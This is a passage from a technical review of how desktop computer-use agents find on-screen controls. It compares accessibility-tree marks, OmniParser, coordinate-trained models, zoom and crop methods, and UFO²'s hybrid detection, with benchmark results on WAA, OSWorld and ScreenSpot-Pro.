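Navi, like UFO, turns the tree into numbered marks instead of passing it to the model as text. It can also draw marks around items that image-recognition programs, such as OmniParser, find in the screenshot. Bonatti and colleagues tested what the tree adds by running Navi with marks from the pixels alone and then with UIA marks as well. The table gives the success rates on WAA, in per cent, without and with the UIA marks.

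| Model | Open-source detectors | Proprietary detectors | OmniParser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 8.6 → 13.1 | 11.3 → 13.1 | 12.5 → 19.5 |
| GPT-4o | 5.2 → 9.8 | 9.3 → 13.3 | 9.4 → 8.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.2 → 2.6 | 5.3 → 7.3 | 2.7 → 4.2 |
| Phi-3-V | 1.3 → 2.0 | 3.2 → 4.0 | 2.0 → 3.5 |

The best-known result is GPT-4V with OmniParser, which Bonatti and colleagues describe as a 57% improvement. That figure is relative, and the absolute gain was seven percentage points, or about eleven of 154 tasks. They explain that imprecise box borders led the model to select the wrong element, and that the accessibility tree supplies accurate borders.

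The other results are less impressive. GPT-4o with OmniParser completed about one fewer task with the UIA marks. GPT-4o mini completed about seven fewer with the open-source detectors, but a few more with the other two. For Phi-3-V, a small model, each change was only one or two tasks. Extra marks make a screen more crowded, which may have hurt a weaker model, but some of these changes are probably chance. Success rose in ten of the twelve comparisons, which is better evidence for the UIA marks than the 57% figure.

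The marks also slow the agent down, because it needs a fresh tree whenever the interface changes. On complex screens, a single query could take Navi several minutes. At two minutes per query, an agent that queries the tree once per step would spend twenty minutes reading it during a ten-step task.

Slow queries no longer seem typical. Wang and colleagues' agent averaged 220 seconds and 17 steps per task on 111 WAA tasks, or about 13 seconds per step, including the model's processing time. Their interface lets the model search for one control or read one part of a window, and it reports what changed after an action, so the agent doesn't have to reread the whole tree each time.

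### When the model gives the wrong number

Accurate boxes don't help if the model mixes up the numbers, as Navi did with the red and yellow swatches. Bonatti and colleagues found that such mismatches between a model's words and the mark it chose often caused failures. They suspect that the models' training data included few images like these, with hundreds of tiny marks. They also think OmniParser did better partly because it adds a short description to each icon, which gives the model words to match.

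UFO's text list should help in the same way, since it would pair the number with the name "Yellow". The model also has to return both the number and the name, so a harness could reject any answer in which the two don't match. Zhang and colleagues don't describe such a check. It would be easy to add, but it wouldn't work for controls without names.

Newer models still differ widely in how well they use marks. *GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) tested models on instructions that depend on a spatial relation, such as clicking the icon to the right of another icon. The models first had to give a coordinate. They then had to choose between two candidates marked with numbers, the correct one and a decoy.

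| Model | Correct with coordinates | Correct with two marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22% | 57% |
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | 10% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31% | 40% |

A model that guesses between two numbers is right half the time. The two smaller models did little better than that, so most of their gains came from having only two options. Only GPT-5 clearly used the numbers well. Jahin and Parvez suggest that Claude Opus 4.7 gained little because it already applies similar logic to unmarked images. That explanation does not fit well with its score below 50%, which points to a problem with how it read or reported the marks.

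A real window also has far more than two marks. Jahin and Parvez note that on crowded screens, neighbouring marks can cover each other or confuse the model. *SCUBA* likewise warns that Set-of-Mark is "not the ultimate solution" to grounding.

### Controls that the tree leaves out or describes badly

UFO's worst result in a single application was in Adobe Acrobat, where it completed three of five requests (60%). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the many control types in Acrobat that UIA doesn't support. Microsoft's documentation for UFO also warns that UIA detection may miss non-standard and custom controls.

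The explanation is plausible, but the score is weak evidence for it. UFO completed three of the five requests, so the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 15% to 95%, and it completed only one more request in PowerPoint. The requests are also a poor test of Acrobat's controls. Two of the three successful requests were questions about a PDF, which GPT-4V could answer largely by reading the page, and the third was to close all open PDFs. Of the two that failed, one required window commands to cascade the PDF windows and close the first, and the other was to find the timeline and milestones in a meeting note.

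It is also unclear at what stage the missing controls were lost. Some may have had no node in the tree. Others may have had a node of a type outside UFO's ten, and a longer list of types would have recovered those. Zhang and colleagues proposed broader remedies, namely the Win32 API, an older Windows interface, and models that detect controls visually. UFO's code now offers Win32 as an alternative source of controls.

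An icon button may have a type and a rectangle but no name in the accessibility tree. A text list shows it only as "Button", so the model can't distinguish between ten of them in a toolbar. Numbered boxes drawn on the screenshot work better, because the model can see, for example, that box 23 is around a printer icon.

It is not clear how often names are missing in Windows programs. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) reports that in a collection of interface data used to build agents, about 43% of the elements counted as needing a description had none. For input controls, the share was 73%. These rates are based on the "content description" field in Android apps, so they may not hold for Windows. They are also somewhat too high because they include decorative images that don't need a description.

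Repeated names cause a similar problem. If each row of a table has its own "Delete" button, a plain text list repeats the same line for every row. A numbered screenshot shows which row each button is in. Wang and colleagues' text version instead keeps enough surrounding context to tell such controls apart. Before each action, the harness also checks the chosen control and rejects the action if that control has disappeared or been replaced.

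**Long lists.** Many programs save memory by creating the rows of a list only as they come into view, a technique called virtualisation. A mailbox with 20,000 messages might have only thirty in the tree. If the user wants a message from last March, a model that treats the tree as complete could conclude that it doesn't exist. UFO can scroll and get a new list, but it may have to do this many times, with a model call each time. Using the mailbox's search field is usually better.

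**Canvases.** Drawing areas are the hardest case. Wang and colleagues note that content a program draws for itself may have no accessible elements. *Tactile* (2026), which describes another accessibility-based tool for agents, adds that an agent may also need to work from the picture for media timelines, image-only controls and remote desktops. In a remote desktop window, the local computer may have only an image of the other machine's screen.

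One WAA task is to open Paint and draw a red circle. The tree can provide the circle tool and the red swatch because both are ordinary controls. But drawing the circle also requires start and end points on the canvas, and there is no control at either point. At best, the harness can label the entire canvas with a single number, which doesn't let the model choose a point within it.

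## Finding controls in the pixels

An agent that works from pixels can draw the red circle in Paint because its model can output the points on the canvas where the drag starts and ends. The drag command in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the interface through which Claude models operate a desktop, takes a start coordinate and an end coordinate.

Agents find controls in a screenshot in two ways. Some use a parser, a separate program that lists the controls for the model to choose from. In others, the model itself outputs the position to click, as the leading general models now do.

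### Listing the controls with a parser

The best-known parser is Microsoft's OmniParser. Microsoft built version 2 from two small models, and an agent can use it like this:

1. A detector draws a rectangle around each region that looks interactive. It is a fine-tuned version of YOLOv8, a fast model for finding objects in images.
2. A captioner describes the function of each region in a few words. It is a fine-tuned version of Florence-2, a model that describes images.
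3. The harness numbers the rectangles on the screenshot, as UFO does with controls from the tree.
4. The model receives the numbered screenshot, the descriptions and the task, and answers with a number.
5. The harness clicks the middle of that rectangle.

The prompt for step 4 can be very short. One in *UI-E2I-Synth* (2025) consists of the descriptions, the task, a question about which box to operate on, and a request for a brief analysis before the answer. Parsing a screenshot takes about 0.6 seconds on an A100, a data-centre chip, or 0.8 seconds on a high-end gaming card.

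The detector learned from screenshots with labelled boxes. Drawing such boxes by hand is slow, so the first version, described in *OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent* (2024), used boxes for clickable elements extracted from the structure of popular web pages. The captioner learned from pictures of icons paired with descriptions of what they do.

Labels are easy to collect from web pages, but web pages differ from desktop programs. According to *CUA-Suite* (2026), a collection of annotated recordings of desktop work, labels derived from page structure often miss canvases and custom-drawn controls. OmniParser's detector may therefore have been trained on few labeled examples of the controls that the accessibility tree also leaves out.

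OmniParser's captions are less reliable than its boxes. Zhao, Chen and Wang (2026), in *WinDeskGround*, used OmniParser to label Windows screenshots for a new test. They found the boxes fairly precise, but the captions were inaccurate enough that they had a much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, write new ones.

Even so, the parser greatly helped the models of early 2025. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test with many small targets, GPT-4o scored 0.8% when it had to give coordinates. Lu, Dhome-Casanova and colleagues report in *OmniParser V2* that it scored 39.6% with OmniParser. GPT-4o evidently recognised many controls whose coordinates it could not give.

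A parser has the same basic limits as the tree, though. The model can't choose a control that the detector missed, and a box around Paint's canvas doesn't provide the two points needed to draw the circle.

### Training a model to click

A coordinate model takes a screenshot and an instruction such as "click the Save button", and outputs a position. Zhao and colleagues describe the usual method, in which the model writes the position as ordinary text, often on a scale from 0 to 1000 in each direction. If *S* is the screenshot, *x* the instruction and *y* the answer, made up of *L* tokens, then the model's probability for that answer is

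P(y | S, x) = P(y₁ | S, x) × P(y₂ | S, x, y₁) × … × P(y_L | S, x, y₁, …, y_L₋₁)

The model produces the coordinates piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it. On a screen 3840 pixels wide, one step on the 0-to-1000 scale is 3.84 pixels, so an icon 16 pixels wide covers only about four steps.

A standard training example consists of a screenshot, an instruction and the correct position in the screenshot. Training raises the probability that the model outputs the text giving that position. The datasets can be very large. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) reports about 10 million samples for UGround, an early coordinate model.

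This kind of training rewards matching the correct text, which isn't quite the same as clicking in the right place. Suppose the correct horizontal position is 500 and the button runs from 480 to 520. An answer of 499 would hit the button, while 900 would miss by a wide margin. But if the model writes one digit at a time, 499 has all three digits wrong and 900 has only one.

Reinforcement learning can fix this by scoring the click itself. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the position falls inside the target's rectangle and 0 if it doesn't. In a common method, the model answers the same instruction several times, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If two of eight answers hit the target, the average is 0.25, so the hits are 0.75 above it and the misses 0.25 below. If all eight miss, their rewards are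 identical and the model learns nothing from them. That is one reason to train first on instruction-to-point pairs, which teach the model to hit the target at least sometimes.

*BiGrounder* (2026) follows this order in its experiments with Qwen3.5 models, using 100,000 samples for supervised training and 10,000 for reinforcement learning. GUI-Spotlight reached 52.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro with only 18,500 samples, but it started from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which already had extensive training in operating interfaces. The same method raised the score of a general model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 26.8% to 38.7%.

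The well-known open models differ in how they were trained and in whether they plan as well as click. ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5 does both, and its training combines supervised and reinforcement learning. OpenCUA learned mostly from recordings of people using computers, and ScaleCUA from data covering several operating systems. GTA1 is more specialised. It learned from a reward for clicking inside the target, and it relies on another model to plan.

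Specialised training now adds less than it used to, because newer general models already locate controls quite well. BiGrounder's method raised Qwen3.5-9B from 65.2% to 65.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, or about eight more targets. The larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gained 0.8 points on the same test and lost half a point on ScreenSpot-V2, which is easier, but it gained four points on a test based on OSWorld screenshots.

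### What counts as a correct click

Grounding accuracy is the share of instructions for which the predicted click falls inside the target's rectangle. With *N* instructions, predicted points *ŷᵢ* and target rectangles *Bᵢ*, it is

Accuracy = (number of *i* for which *ŷᵢ* lies inside *Bᵢ*) / N

If a model outputs a rectangle instead of a point, evaluators usually treat the rectangle's centre as the click. A click just inside the target control's edge scores the same as one in the middle. All misses also score the same, though clicking "Don't Save" instead of "Save" does much more harm than clicking an empty patch of the window.

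*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test whose results most developers now report. It has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from 23 applications and three operating systems. Nearly two thirds of the targets (1,020) are on Windows, in programs such as AutoCAD, Photoshop, MATLAB and PowerPoint. People with at least five years' experience of a program took the screenshots while working and marked the targets immediately. At least two annotators then reviewed each one.

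Most of the screens are larger than 1920 by 1080, and some screenshots span two monitors. A target takes up 0.07% of the image on average, compared with 2.01% in the original ScreenSpot. On a 3840 by 2160 screen, 0.07% is a square about 76 pixels wide, and a small toolbar icon is much smaller.

Li and colleagues also divide the targets into text and icons. A target counts as an icon only if it has no text label, so a button with both a picture and a word counts as text. Text makes up 62.6% of the targets.

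Grounding accuracy measures whether a model can locate the right control, not whether an agent can finish a task. For the ScreenSpot-Pro instruction "delete file or folder", the model only has to point at the right button in a still image, and no click is carried out. In a real task, it would first have to find and select the file, and afterwards check that the correct file was gone.

Small error rates can also add up. If an agent needed ten clicks, had a 92.7% chance of hitting each target, and could never correct a miss, it would finish only 47% of the time. A real agent can notice a miss in the next screenshot and try again, and most everyday targets are bigger than those in ScreenSpot-Pro. But this calculation also ignores other errors, such as choosing the wrong target or stopping too early.

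Results for current models show this difference. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports a score of 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, almost 16 points above the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On OSWorld 2.0, which consists of complete desktop tasks, Astra leads by only about seven points (72.6% against 65.7%, including partial credit).

### How shrinking the image affects small targets

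Many systems shrink a screenshot before the model processes it, because large images take more computation and models have size limits. If a harness reduces a screen from 3840 to 1280 pixels wide, everything becomes a third as wide, and a 16-pixel icon is only about 5.3 pixels across. If the model aims for the icon's centre but is off by 3 pixels horizontally in the smaller image, the click lands 9 pixels off on the real screen. It misses the icon, whose edge is 8 pixels from its centre.

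The icon also loses detail as it shrinks from 256 pixels to about 28, which may not be enough to distinguish "Save" from "Save As".

Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (May 2026) works through the same case with a checkbox and gives the image size limits for the Claude models of that time. OpenAI's models accept larger images. The setting recommended in its *Computer use* guide keeps screenshots at full resolution up to 10.24 million pixels, more than the 8.3 million in a 3840 by 2160 screen. The table shows how these limits affect the 16-pixel icon.

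| Image the model receives | Where the size comes from | Width of the icon | Distance from centre to edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1280 × 720 | Anthropic's suggested starting point for Claude 4.6 models | 5.3 pixels | 2.7 pixels |
| 1430 × 804 | The most that the Claude 4.6 limits allow | 6.0 pixels | 3.0 pixels |
| 2576 × 1449 | The most that the Claude Opus 4.7 limits allow | 10.7 pixels | 5.4 pixels |
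| 3840 × 2160 | Full size, within OpenAI's limit | 16 pixels | 8 pixels |

After the model outputs a position, the harness has to convert it to coordinates on the real screen. In the 1280-pixel case, it multiplies both coordinates by three, so (640, 360) becomes (1920, 1080). If it skips this step, nearly every click lands too high and too far to the left.

A similar mistake can happen without the developer noticing. If a screenshot exceeds the limit, Anthropic's service shrinks it before passing it to the model, but the harness still treats the model's coordinates as positions in the original. Anthropic calls this the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. It advises developers to shrink screenshots before sending them, whereas OpenAI recommends sending them at full size. Each recommendation fits what that company's models can accept.

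### Zooming in on part of the screen

The obvious remedy is to let the model look at a smaller area in more detail. Li and colleagues tested a simple version called ReGround. With invented numbers, one click works like this:

1. The model sees the whole screen at 1280 by 720 and guesses that the icon is at (900, 200). On the real screen, that is (2700, 600).
2. The harness cuts a square of 1024 by 1024 pixels around that point from the original screenshot. Its top-left corner is at (2188, 88).
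3. The model searches the square, where the icon is its full 16 pixels wide, and answers (530, 498).
4. The harness adds the corner's position to the answer and clicks at (2718, 586).

ReGround raised the score of OS-Atlas-7B, the best model tested, from 18.9% to 40.2%. The size of the square crop mattered a lot. With 512-pixel squares, the score was only 25.1%, probably because the crop left out too much of the surrounding screen. The best size differed for UGround, another model, so a harness needs to match the crop size to the model.

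ReGround's weakness is that it depends on the first guess. In the "delete file or folder" example, the model's first guess was in a code editor in the background, so the crop centred on the wrong window and the second attempt couldn't correct the error.

Li and colleagues' own method, ScreenSeekeR, uses GPT-4o to suggest areas to search. In the same example, GPT-4o picked out the open File Explorer window and then the bar at its top. It can also use the likely neighbours of a control, since a "new" button is often near a "delete" button. OS-Atlas then locates the target within the suggested area. The combination scored 48.1%, while GPT-4o alone scored 0.8%. GPT-4o couldn't give accurate coordinates, but it could still help narrow the search based on how programs usually arrange their controls.

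Cropping doesn't always help. Anthropic found no consistent improvement from drawing a coordinate grid on screenshots or from cutting them into tiles and sending each tile separately, though it gives no figures. Fixed tiles may do worse than ReGround's squares because they can cut a toolbar in half and the model still has to work out which tile to use.

Claude models now have a zoom command that returns a chosen region at full resolution, but the model still has to give its click in the coordinates of the full screenshot. If that screenshot is 1280 pixels wide, zooming can show what a tiny icon is, but the click must still land on a target about five pixels across. ReGround avoids this problem because the harness converts the coordinates.

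Zooming still brings large gains for smaller models. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (November 2026) describes SPARK, a method that picks out regions for the model to inspect without changing the model itself. It raised Qwen3-VL's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 54.8% to 68.7%. Scores on icons rose even more, from 14.1% to 40.6% in engineering programs, from 35.8% to 67.9% in office programs, and from 27.0% to 56.2% in operating-system tasks.

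### Scores in 2026

The table lists results on ScreenSpot-Pro, with three from 2025 to show the change.

| Model | Date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 0.8% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 2025 | 18.9% |
| GPT-4o with OmniParser V2 | 2025 | 39.6% |
| BiGrounder-4B | November 2026 | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-VL with SPARK | November 2026 | 68.7% |
| GroundAnything | September 2026 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 76.9% |
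| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.5 with cropping | October 2026 | 87.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 92.7% |

OpenAI published the figures for Sol, Fable and Astra, all measured without tools. The Fable score comes from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. The GPT-5.5 result comes from a comparison in *MHVF* (2026) and uses GUI-Lens, a method that crops in stages. *GroundAnything* (2026) describes an open approach that raised its base model's score from 65.3% to 76.0%.

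Two years ago, a general model needed a parser to do anything useful on this test. The strongest models no longer need one, and the best of them, working alone, now scores higher than every combination in the table. A parser can still help a small or cheap model, and it provides a list of controls that a harness can check or combine with other sources.

Icons have been much harder to locate than text. OS-Atlas-7B found 28.1% of the text targets and 4.0% of the icons. In a comparison in *GroundGUI* (2026), a later model, GUI-G²-7B, scored between 55.8% and 77.1% on text across the six groups of programs, and between 12.5% and 32.7% on icons. A model can match a text target to the words of the instruction, but it has to interpret the picture on an icon. Li and colleagues add that icons in professional programs often have specialised meanings that rarely occur on the web, where much of the training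 data comes from.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't give Astra separate scores for text and icons. Astra missed 7.3% of all targets, and a little over 37% of the targets are icons. Even if every miss was an icon, Astra found about 80% of the icons. The gap between text and icons is therefore much smaller than it was, though it may not have closed.

### Overlapping windows

Most ScreenSpot-Pro screenshots show fairly orderly screens, but many people work with many overlapping windows open. WinDeskGround, by Zhao and colleagues, is a test for cluttered Windows desktops. They collected 585 screenshots of single windows and 1,356 instructions, from programs including Word, Chrome, WeChat and PowerShell. They then used software to arrange the windows on a Windows 11 desktop, setting how many there were, how much of the target was visible, and how many similar-looking controls were nearby.

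The number of windows had little effect by itself. The three best models, UGround, UI-TARS-1.5 and InfiGUI-G1, scored between about 70% and 80% with up to twelve windows on the screen. Covering part of the target lowered scores far more. When only 30% to 50% of it was visible, every model scored below 20%. In one case, another window partly covered a "Paste" menu item that a person could still recognize, and UGround selected a similar icon that was fully visible.

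Zhao and colleagues also combined the difficulties into five levels. At the second level, with four to six windows and 80% to 90% of the target visible, InfiGUI-G1 scored 61.6%. At the fifth, with ten to fifteen windows and less than half of the target visible, the best models scored 10% to 11%.

Some of that drop comes from the test itself. In a check of the labels, only 79.6% of the target boxes at the hardest level were accurate, and 15.4% of the instructions had more than one valid target. These flaws would keep even a perfect model well below 100%, but they can't explain a score of 10%. The test is also biased toward higher scores, because Zhao and colleagues chose their targets from controls that OmniParser had found, so any control it missed could not be in the test.

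The five models are all from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better. A working agent can also bring the right window to the front before clicking, which the test doesn't allow.

### What a screenshot cannot show

A screenshot doesn't always show whether a button is disabled, and better vision can't recover information that isn't there. Disabled buttons are often grey, but some designers also use pale grey for buttons that work. UIA's IsEnabled field records whether a button is enabled, though it can be wrong. An agent with only pixels may have to click the button and see whether anything changes.

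Closed menus are invisible as well. To find a command, the agent has to know or guess which menu contains it, and then open that menu. *GlassGround* (2026) lists a recent test, IGG, that covers targets that appear only after some interaction. Even an open menu can be missing from the screenshot. Anthropic describes drop-down menus that the operating system draws outside the part of the browser that the harness captures. The model then seems to fail at a simple click, but the menu was never in its screenshot. Keyboard navigation can get around this.

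Screenshots also leave out list rows that are scrolled out of view. A screenshot of a folder with 400 files may show 25, and the scroll bar gives only a rough idea of how many more there are. The accessibility tree includes the rest if the program doesn't use virtualisation, but an agent with only pixels always has to scroll or search for them.

An icon without a label may be ambiguous. *CUA-Suite* notes that a triangle pointing right can play a song in a music program and run code in a programming tool. The surroundings usually make the meaning clear, but they help less in a program like Origin, which scientists use for data analysis and whose toolbars hold rows of small specialised icons. The agent can hover over an icon and wait for a tooltip, but each icon it checks takes an extra action and screenshot.

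## Merging the accessibility tree with what is visible

The accessibility tree can omit a visible button, and a screenshot doesn't reliably show whether a button is enabled, so UFO² can combine the two. It takes the controls that UIA reports and adds any others that OmniParser-v2, the parser described above, detects in the screenshot. The model still chooses a control by number, as in the original UFO, but the controls added from the screenshot are now numbered too.

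### How UFO² builds the merged list

Microsoft's *Hybrid Control Detection* and the UFO² paper by Zhang and colleagues describe the same procedure:

1. The harness asks UIA for the controls in the application's window and keeps those that are visible and enabled.
2. It sends a screenshot to OmniParser-v2, which returns a rectangle for each item that looks interactive.
3. It compares each visual rectangle with every UIA rectangle. If the overlap with any of them exceeds 10%, it discards the visual one as a duplicate.
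4. It wraps each remaining visual item in an object that looks like a UIA control to the rest of the program.
5. It numbers the whole list and draws the numbers on the screenshot.

Unlike real UIA controls, the wrapped items have no provider, so the harness can click on an item's position but can't query whether it is ticked. If OmniParser gives no type, the code sets the type to "Button", and if OmniParser gives no name, the name stays empty.

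"Overlap" here means intersection over union (IoU), the area that two rectangles share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

The overlap is 100% for identical rectangles and 0% for rectangles that don't touch. Two detectors rarely draw the same box around a button, so the threshold has to be fairly low. Suppose UIA reports a button as 80 by 30 pixels, and OmniParser draws a 50 by 20 box around the words on it. The overlap is 1,000 / 2,400, or about 42%, and the harness correctly drops the second box.

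### An icon inside a toolbar

The rule works less well when UIA lists a container but not its contents. Suppose UIA reports a toolbar but none of its icons, and OmniParser finds a 24-by-24-pixel icon entirely inside it. The shared area is the icon's 576 square pixels, and the combined area is that of the toolbar. The sizes in this table are invented to illustrate the published rule and are not results from Zhang and colleagues.

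| What UIA lists around the icon | Size in pixels | Overlap | The icon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long toolbar | 400 × 30 | 4.8% | Kept |
| Toolbar at the limit | 192 × 30 | 10.0% | Kept |
| Short toolbar | 150 × 30 | 12.8% | Lost |
| Group of three icons | 80 × 30 | 24.0% | Lost |
| Drawing canvas | 800 × 600 | 0.1% | Kept |

In all five cases, the icon is equally visible but missing from the accessibility tree. The merging rule drops it whenever the container's area is less than ten times the icon's. The rule therefore works well for large custom-drawn surfaces but poorly for compact palettes of small tools.

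How often this happens depends on which containers are compared. The default list of permitted control types in Microsoft's *System Configuration (system.yaml)* has grown from UFO's original ten to fifteen and now includes check boxes. It also includes Group, but not ToolBar. If the harness applies this list before merging, a toolbar declared as a ToolBar can't remove an icon, but one that its developer declared as a Group can.

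The opposite mistake, numbering one control twice, can also happen. If a menu item is 300 by 24 pixels and OmniParser draws a 40 by 14 box around the word "Save", the overlap is only 7.8%, so the boxes aren't merged and the item gets two numbers. This is mostly harmless because clicking either one selects the same item, but it adds clutter.

Developers can change the threshold, but Microsoft recommends keeping it at 10%, warning that a lower value may lose controls and a higher one may leave duplicates. At 15%, the harness would keep the icon in the short toolbar, but it would also keep more duplicates. No threshold can fix both errors, because an icon inside a toolbar and a label inside a button are both small boxes within bigger ones. The harness would need to distinguish containers, such as toolbars, from controls that can be pressed, such as buttons. The tree often provides that information,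 but the published rule doesn't use it.

When the harness discards an OmniParser box as a duplicate of a UIA element, it also discards OmniParser's description of that element. For example, if UIA lists a toolbar button without a name, OmniParser may well describe the same button as a printer icon, but the harness drops that description because the two boxes overlap. The button then has no name in the text list, although the model can still see it in the screenshot.

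### What the merged list added in 2025

Zhang and colleagues tested UIA alone, OmniParser-v2 alone and the merged list, each with GPT-4o and with o1. The task counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Source of controls | Model | WAA (154 tasks) | OSWorld-W (49 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UIA alone | GPT-4o | 23.4% (36) | 22.4% (11) |
| OmniParser-v2 alone | GPT-4o | 26.6% (41) | 14.3% (7) |
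| Merged | GPT-4o | 26.6% (41) | 22.4% (11) |
| UIA alone | o1 | 25.3% (39) | 24.5% (12) |
| OmniParser-v2 alone | o1 | 20.8% (32) | 14.3% (7) |
| Merged | o1 | 27.9% (43) | 28.6% (14) |

The merged list did slightly better than UIA alone in three of four comparisons and equally well in the other. With GPT-4o, agents using it completed five more tasks on WAA and the same number on OSWorld-W. With o1, they completed four more on WAA and two more on OSWorld-W. Differences this small could be partly due to chance, since agents vary from run to run, though it is mildly reassuring that the merged list never did worse.

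Vision alone did worse than UIA alone in three of the four comparisons, by four, five and seven tasks. The exception is GPT-4o on WAA, where vision alone matched the merged list, so adding the tree did not improve the score. The losses on OSWorld-W are easier to explain because most of its tasks use Microsoft Office, which exposes accurate control names and borders through UIA. An agent that relies on OmniParser loses that information and gains little.

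The harness discarded 27.9% and 56.7% of the visual boxes, apparently for WAA and OSWorld-W in that order, which fits this explanation. A larger share of OmniParser's boxes seems to have duplicated controls that UIA had already listed in Office than in the mixed programs of WAA. But not all the boxes the harness kept were useful controls that UIA had missed, since some were probably duplicates under the threshold or things that only looked clickable.

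The UFO² paper gives two sets of baseline scores for OSWorld-W. In the main comparison, the basic version of UFO² scored 16.3% (eight tasks) with either model. In the test of control detection, "UIA" scored 22.4% and 24.5% with the two models. Native API calls seem to account for the difference. In a separate experiment on those calls, both models scored 16.3% without them, and 22.4% and 24.5% with them. The WAA baselines are the same throughout the paper, which fits this explanation because Zhang and colleagues made no such calls available for WAA.

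If that is right, the baseline agent in the OSWorld-W detection test didn't depend wholly on visible controls. An agent that can save a Word document with one call doesn't need to find the Save button, so a better list of buttons would have helped it less. The WAA results are therefore the cleaner test of the merged list.

### Why so few failures became successes

Zhang and colleagues attributed more than 62% of the basic agent's failures on WAA to controls it couldn't detect. They report that the merged list turned only up to 9.86% of these failures into successes, a share they call the control recovery ratio.

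That figure is for WAA and is consistent with seven recoveries out of 71 failures. Despite the words "up to", the ratios for OSWorld-W are higher, at 12.5% with GPT-4o and 25.0% with o1, but these are consistent with just one and two recoveries, respectively, out of eight failures. On WAA, the agent with GPT-4o recovered seven failures but its score rose by only five tasks, so it must also have failed at least two tasks that it had completed with UIA alone.

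One reason for the low recovery is that a model that sees a control still has to choose it and know what to do next. For example, Navi's font-size slider was missing from its list of controls. If the slider had been numbered, the agent could have grabbed it, but it would still have had to work out how far to drag it and whether to press "OK" afterwards. A reviewer who assigns one cause to each failed run will record the missing slider and can't see the mistakes that would have come later.

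This is probably only part of the explanation. If 71 WAA tasks failed on detection, the other 83 did not, and GPT-4o completed 36 of those (43%). If the merged list had supplied every missing control, and the 71 tasks were no harder in other ways, we would expect about 31 recoveries, but there were only seven. Either many of the controls were still missing or the tasks were harder in other ways, and both seem likely.

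Results on LibreOffice, which supports UIA incompletely, suggest the same. WAA's office tasks use LibreOffice, and GPT-4o's success rate on them rose from 2.3% with the basic UFO² to 4.7% with the full system, which appears to be one extra task. The full system also had the knowledge store, so the merged list may not be responsible for the gain.

### The cost of a second detector

Building the merged list added about one second to each step, mostly to run OmniParser. That is modest compared with the roughly ten seconds the model took to reply. But Zhang and colleagues ran OmniParser on a separate machine with an A100 GPU, which an office worker's laptop doesn't have.

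Microsoft gives mixed advice on using the merged mode. Its *Visual Control Detection (OmniParser)* recommends the mode for maximum coverage, but its settings page makes UIA alone the default, so UFO² does no visual detection unless the user changes the setting. The page also keeps UIA alone in the configuration for production use and describes OmniParser as slow and requiring a graphics processor. It no longer lists the older Win32 interface as a source of controls, which leaves OmniParser as the only listed alternative to UIA.

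A user who does turn on the merged mode may lose it without noticing. If the call to OmniParser fails, the code prints a warning and returns an empty list, and the agent continues with only the controls that UIA finds. This is sensible for a background program, but a user would have to check the logs to learn why a button was missing.

### Structure first, with vision in reserve

UFO² runs both detectors at every step when its merged mode is on. Two designs from 2026 instead start with the tree and use the screenshot only when they have to.

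*Tactile* (July 2026) describes a set of tools that an existing agent can call. The tools rely on three kinds of evidence, in this order:

- the accessibility tree, where the program provides a usable one
- text that a recognition program reads off the screen, together with its position
- the picture itself, where neither of these helps.

The tools give the model a ranked list of possible targets, each labelled with the evidence behind it. If the tree contains an enabled "Send" button, the harness can trigger its press function directly. If only text recognition finds "Send", the harness clicks the middle of the word. In the video editor CapCut, the agent can find the menus and export buttons in the tree but has to operate the timeline and its trim handles by sight.

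Tactile also treats overlaps differently from UFO². Where recognised text lies over a button from the tree, the harness can use it to strengthen the button's label instead of discarding the text. This would help with the nameless printer button if the word "Print" appeared on it, but not if it showed only an icon. Text inside a canvas remains a separate target.

Unlike a merged list, a fallback requires something to notice when the accessibility tree isn't good enough. This is easy when the tree has no controls, but a tree that has forty good buttons and is missing one looks fine, and an agent may try several wrong buttons before it turns to the picture. Large trees create another risk, because Tactile has to shorten them for the model and can cut an item that the agent needs later. In a test in Zoom, the number of elements grew from 52 to 468 as the agent opened the scheduling window and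 its date picker.

The main test used tasks in the style of macOSWorld, a benchmark for Apple computers, with OpenAI's Codex as the agent. Codex completed 41.1% of the tasks alone and 50.0% with Tactile. The percentages fit a total of about 150 tasks, which would make the gain roughly thirteen tasks. Success rose from 45.2% to 55.3% in programs that described their important controls well, and from 27.8% to 33.3% in programs that didn't, which looks like two more tasks out of 36. One would expect this pattern if most of the gain came from the tree.

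*Tactile* also reports gains of 2.1 to 11.5 percentage points for four agents in a second test, on 96 tasks, but this is much weaker evidence. The "with Tactile" score counts a task as completed if the agent succeeded in any of three settings, one of which was without Tactile. Having three tries instead of one would raise the score even if the tool did nothing. For example, if an agent had a 50% chance of completing each task in a quarter of the set, the best of three tries would complete 87.5% of those tasks instead of 50%, raising the total by more than nine points. *Tactile* calls these scores an upper bound.

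Neither test provides much direct evidence about Windows. UIA and Apple's interface provide similar information, but Tactile's Windows support is at an early stage, and the quality of each tree depends on the program.

LUMOS, a Windows design from June 2026, relies even more heavily on the tree. Thota would use screenshots only where a program provides no usable structure, and the prototype draws on UIA and, for websites, the structure of the page. The harness can also run the reverse of the usual query, giving UIA a point on the screen and getting back the control there, with its name, role and state. The agent can use this to check a target without having the model interpret an image.

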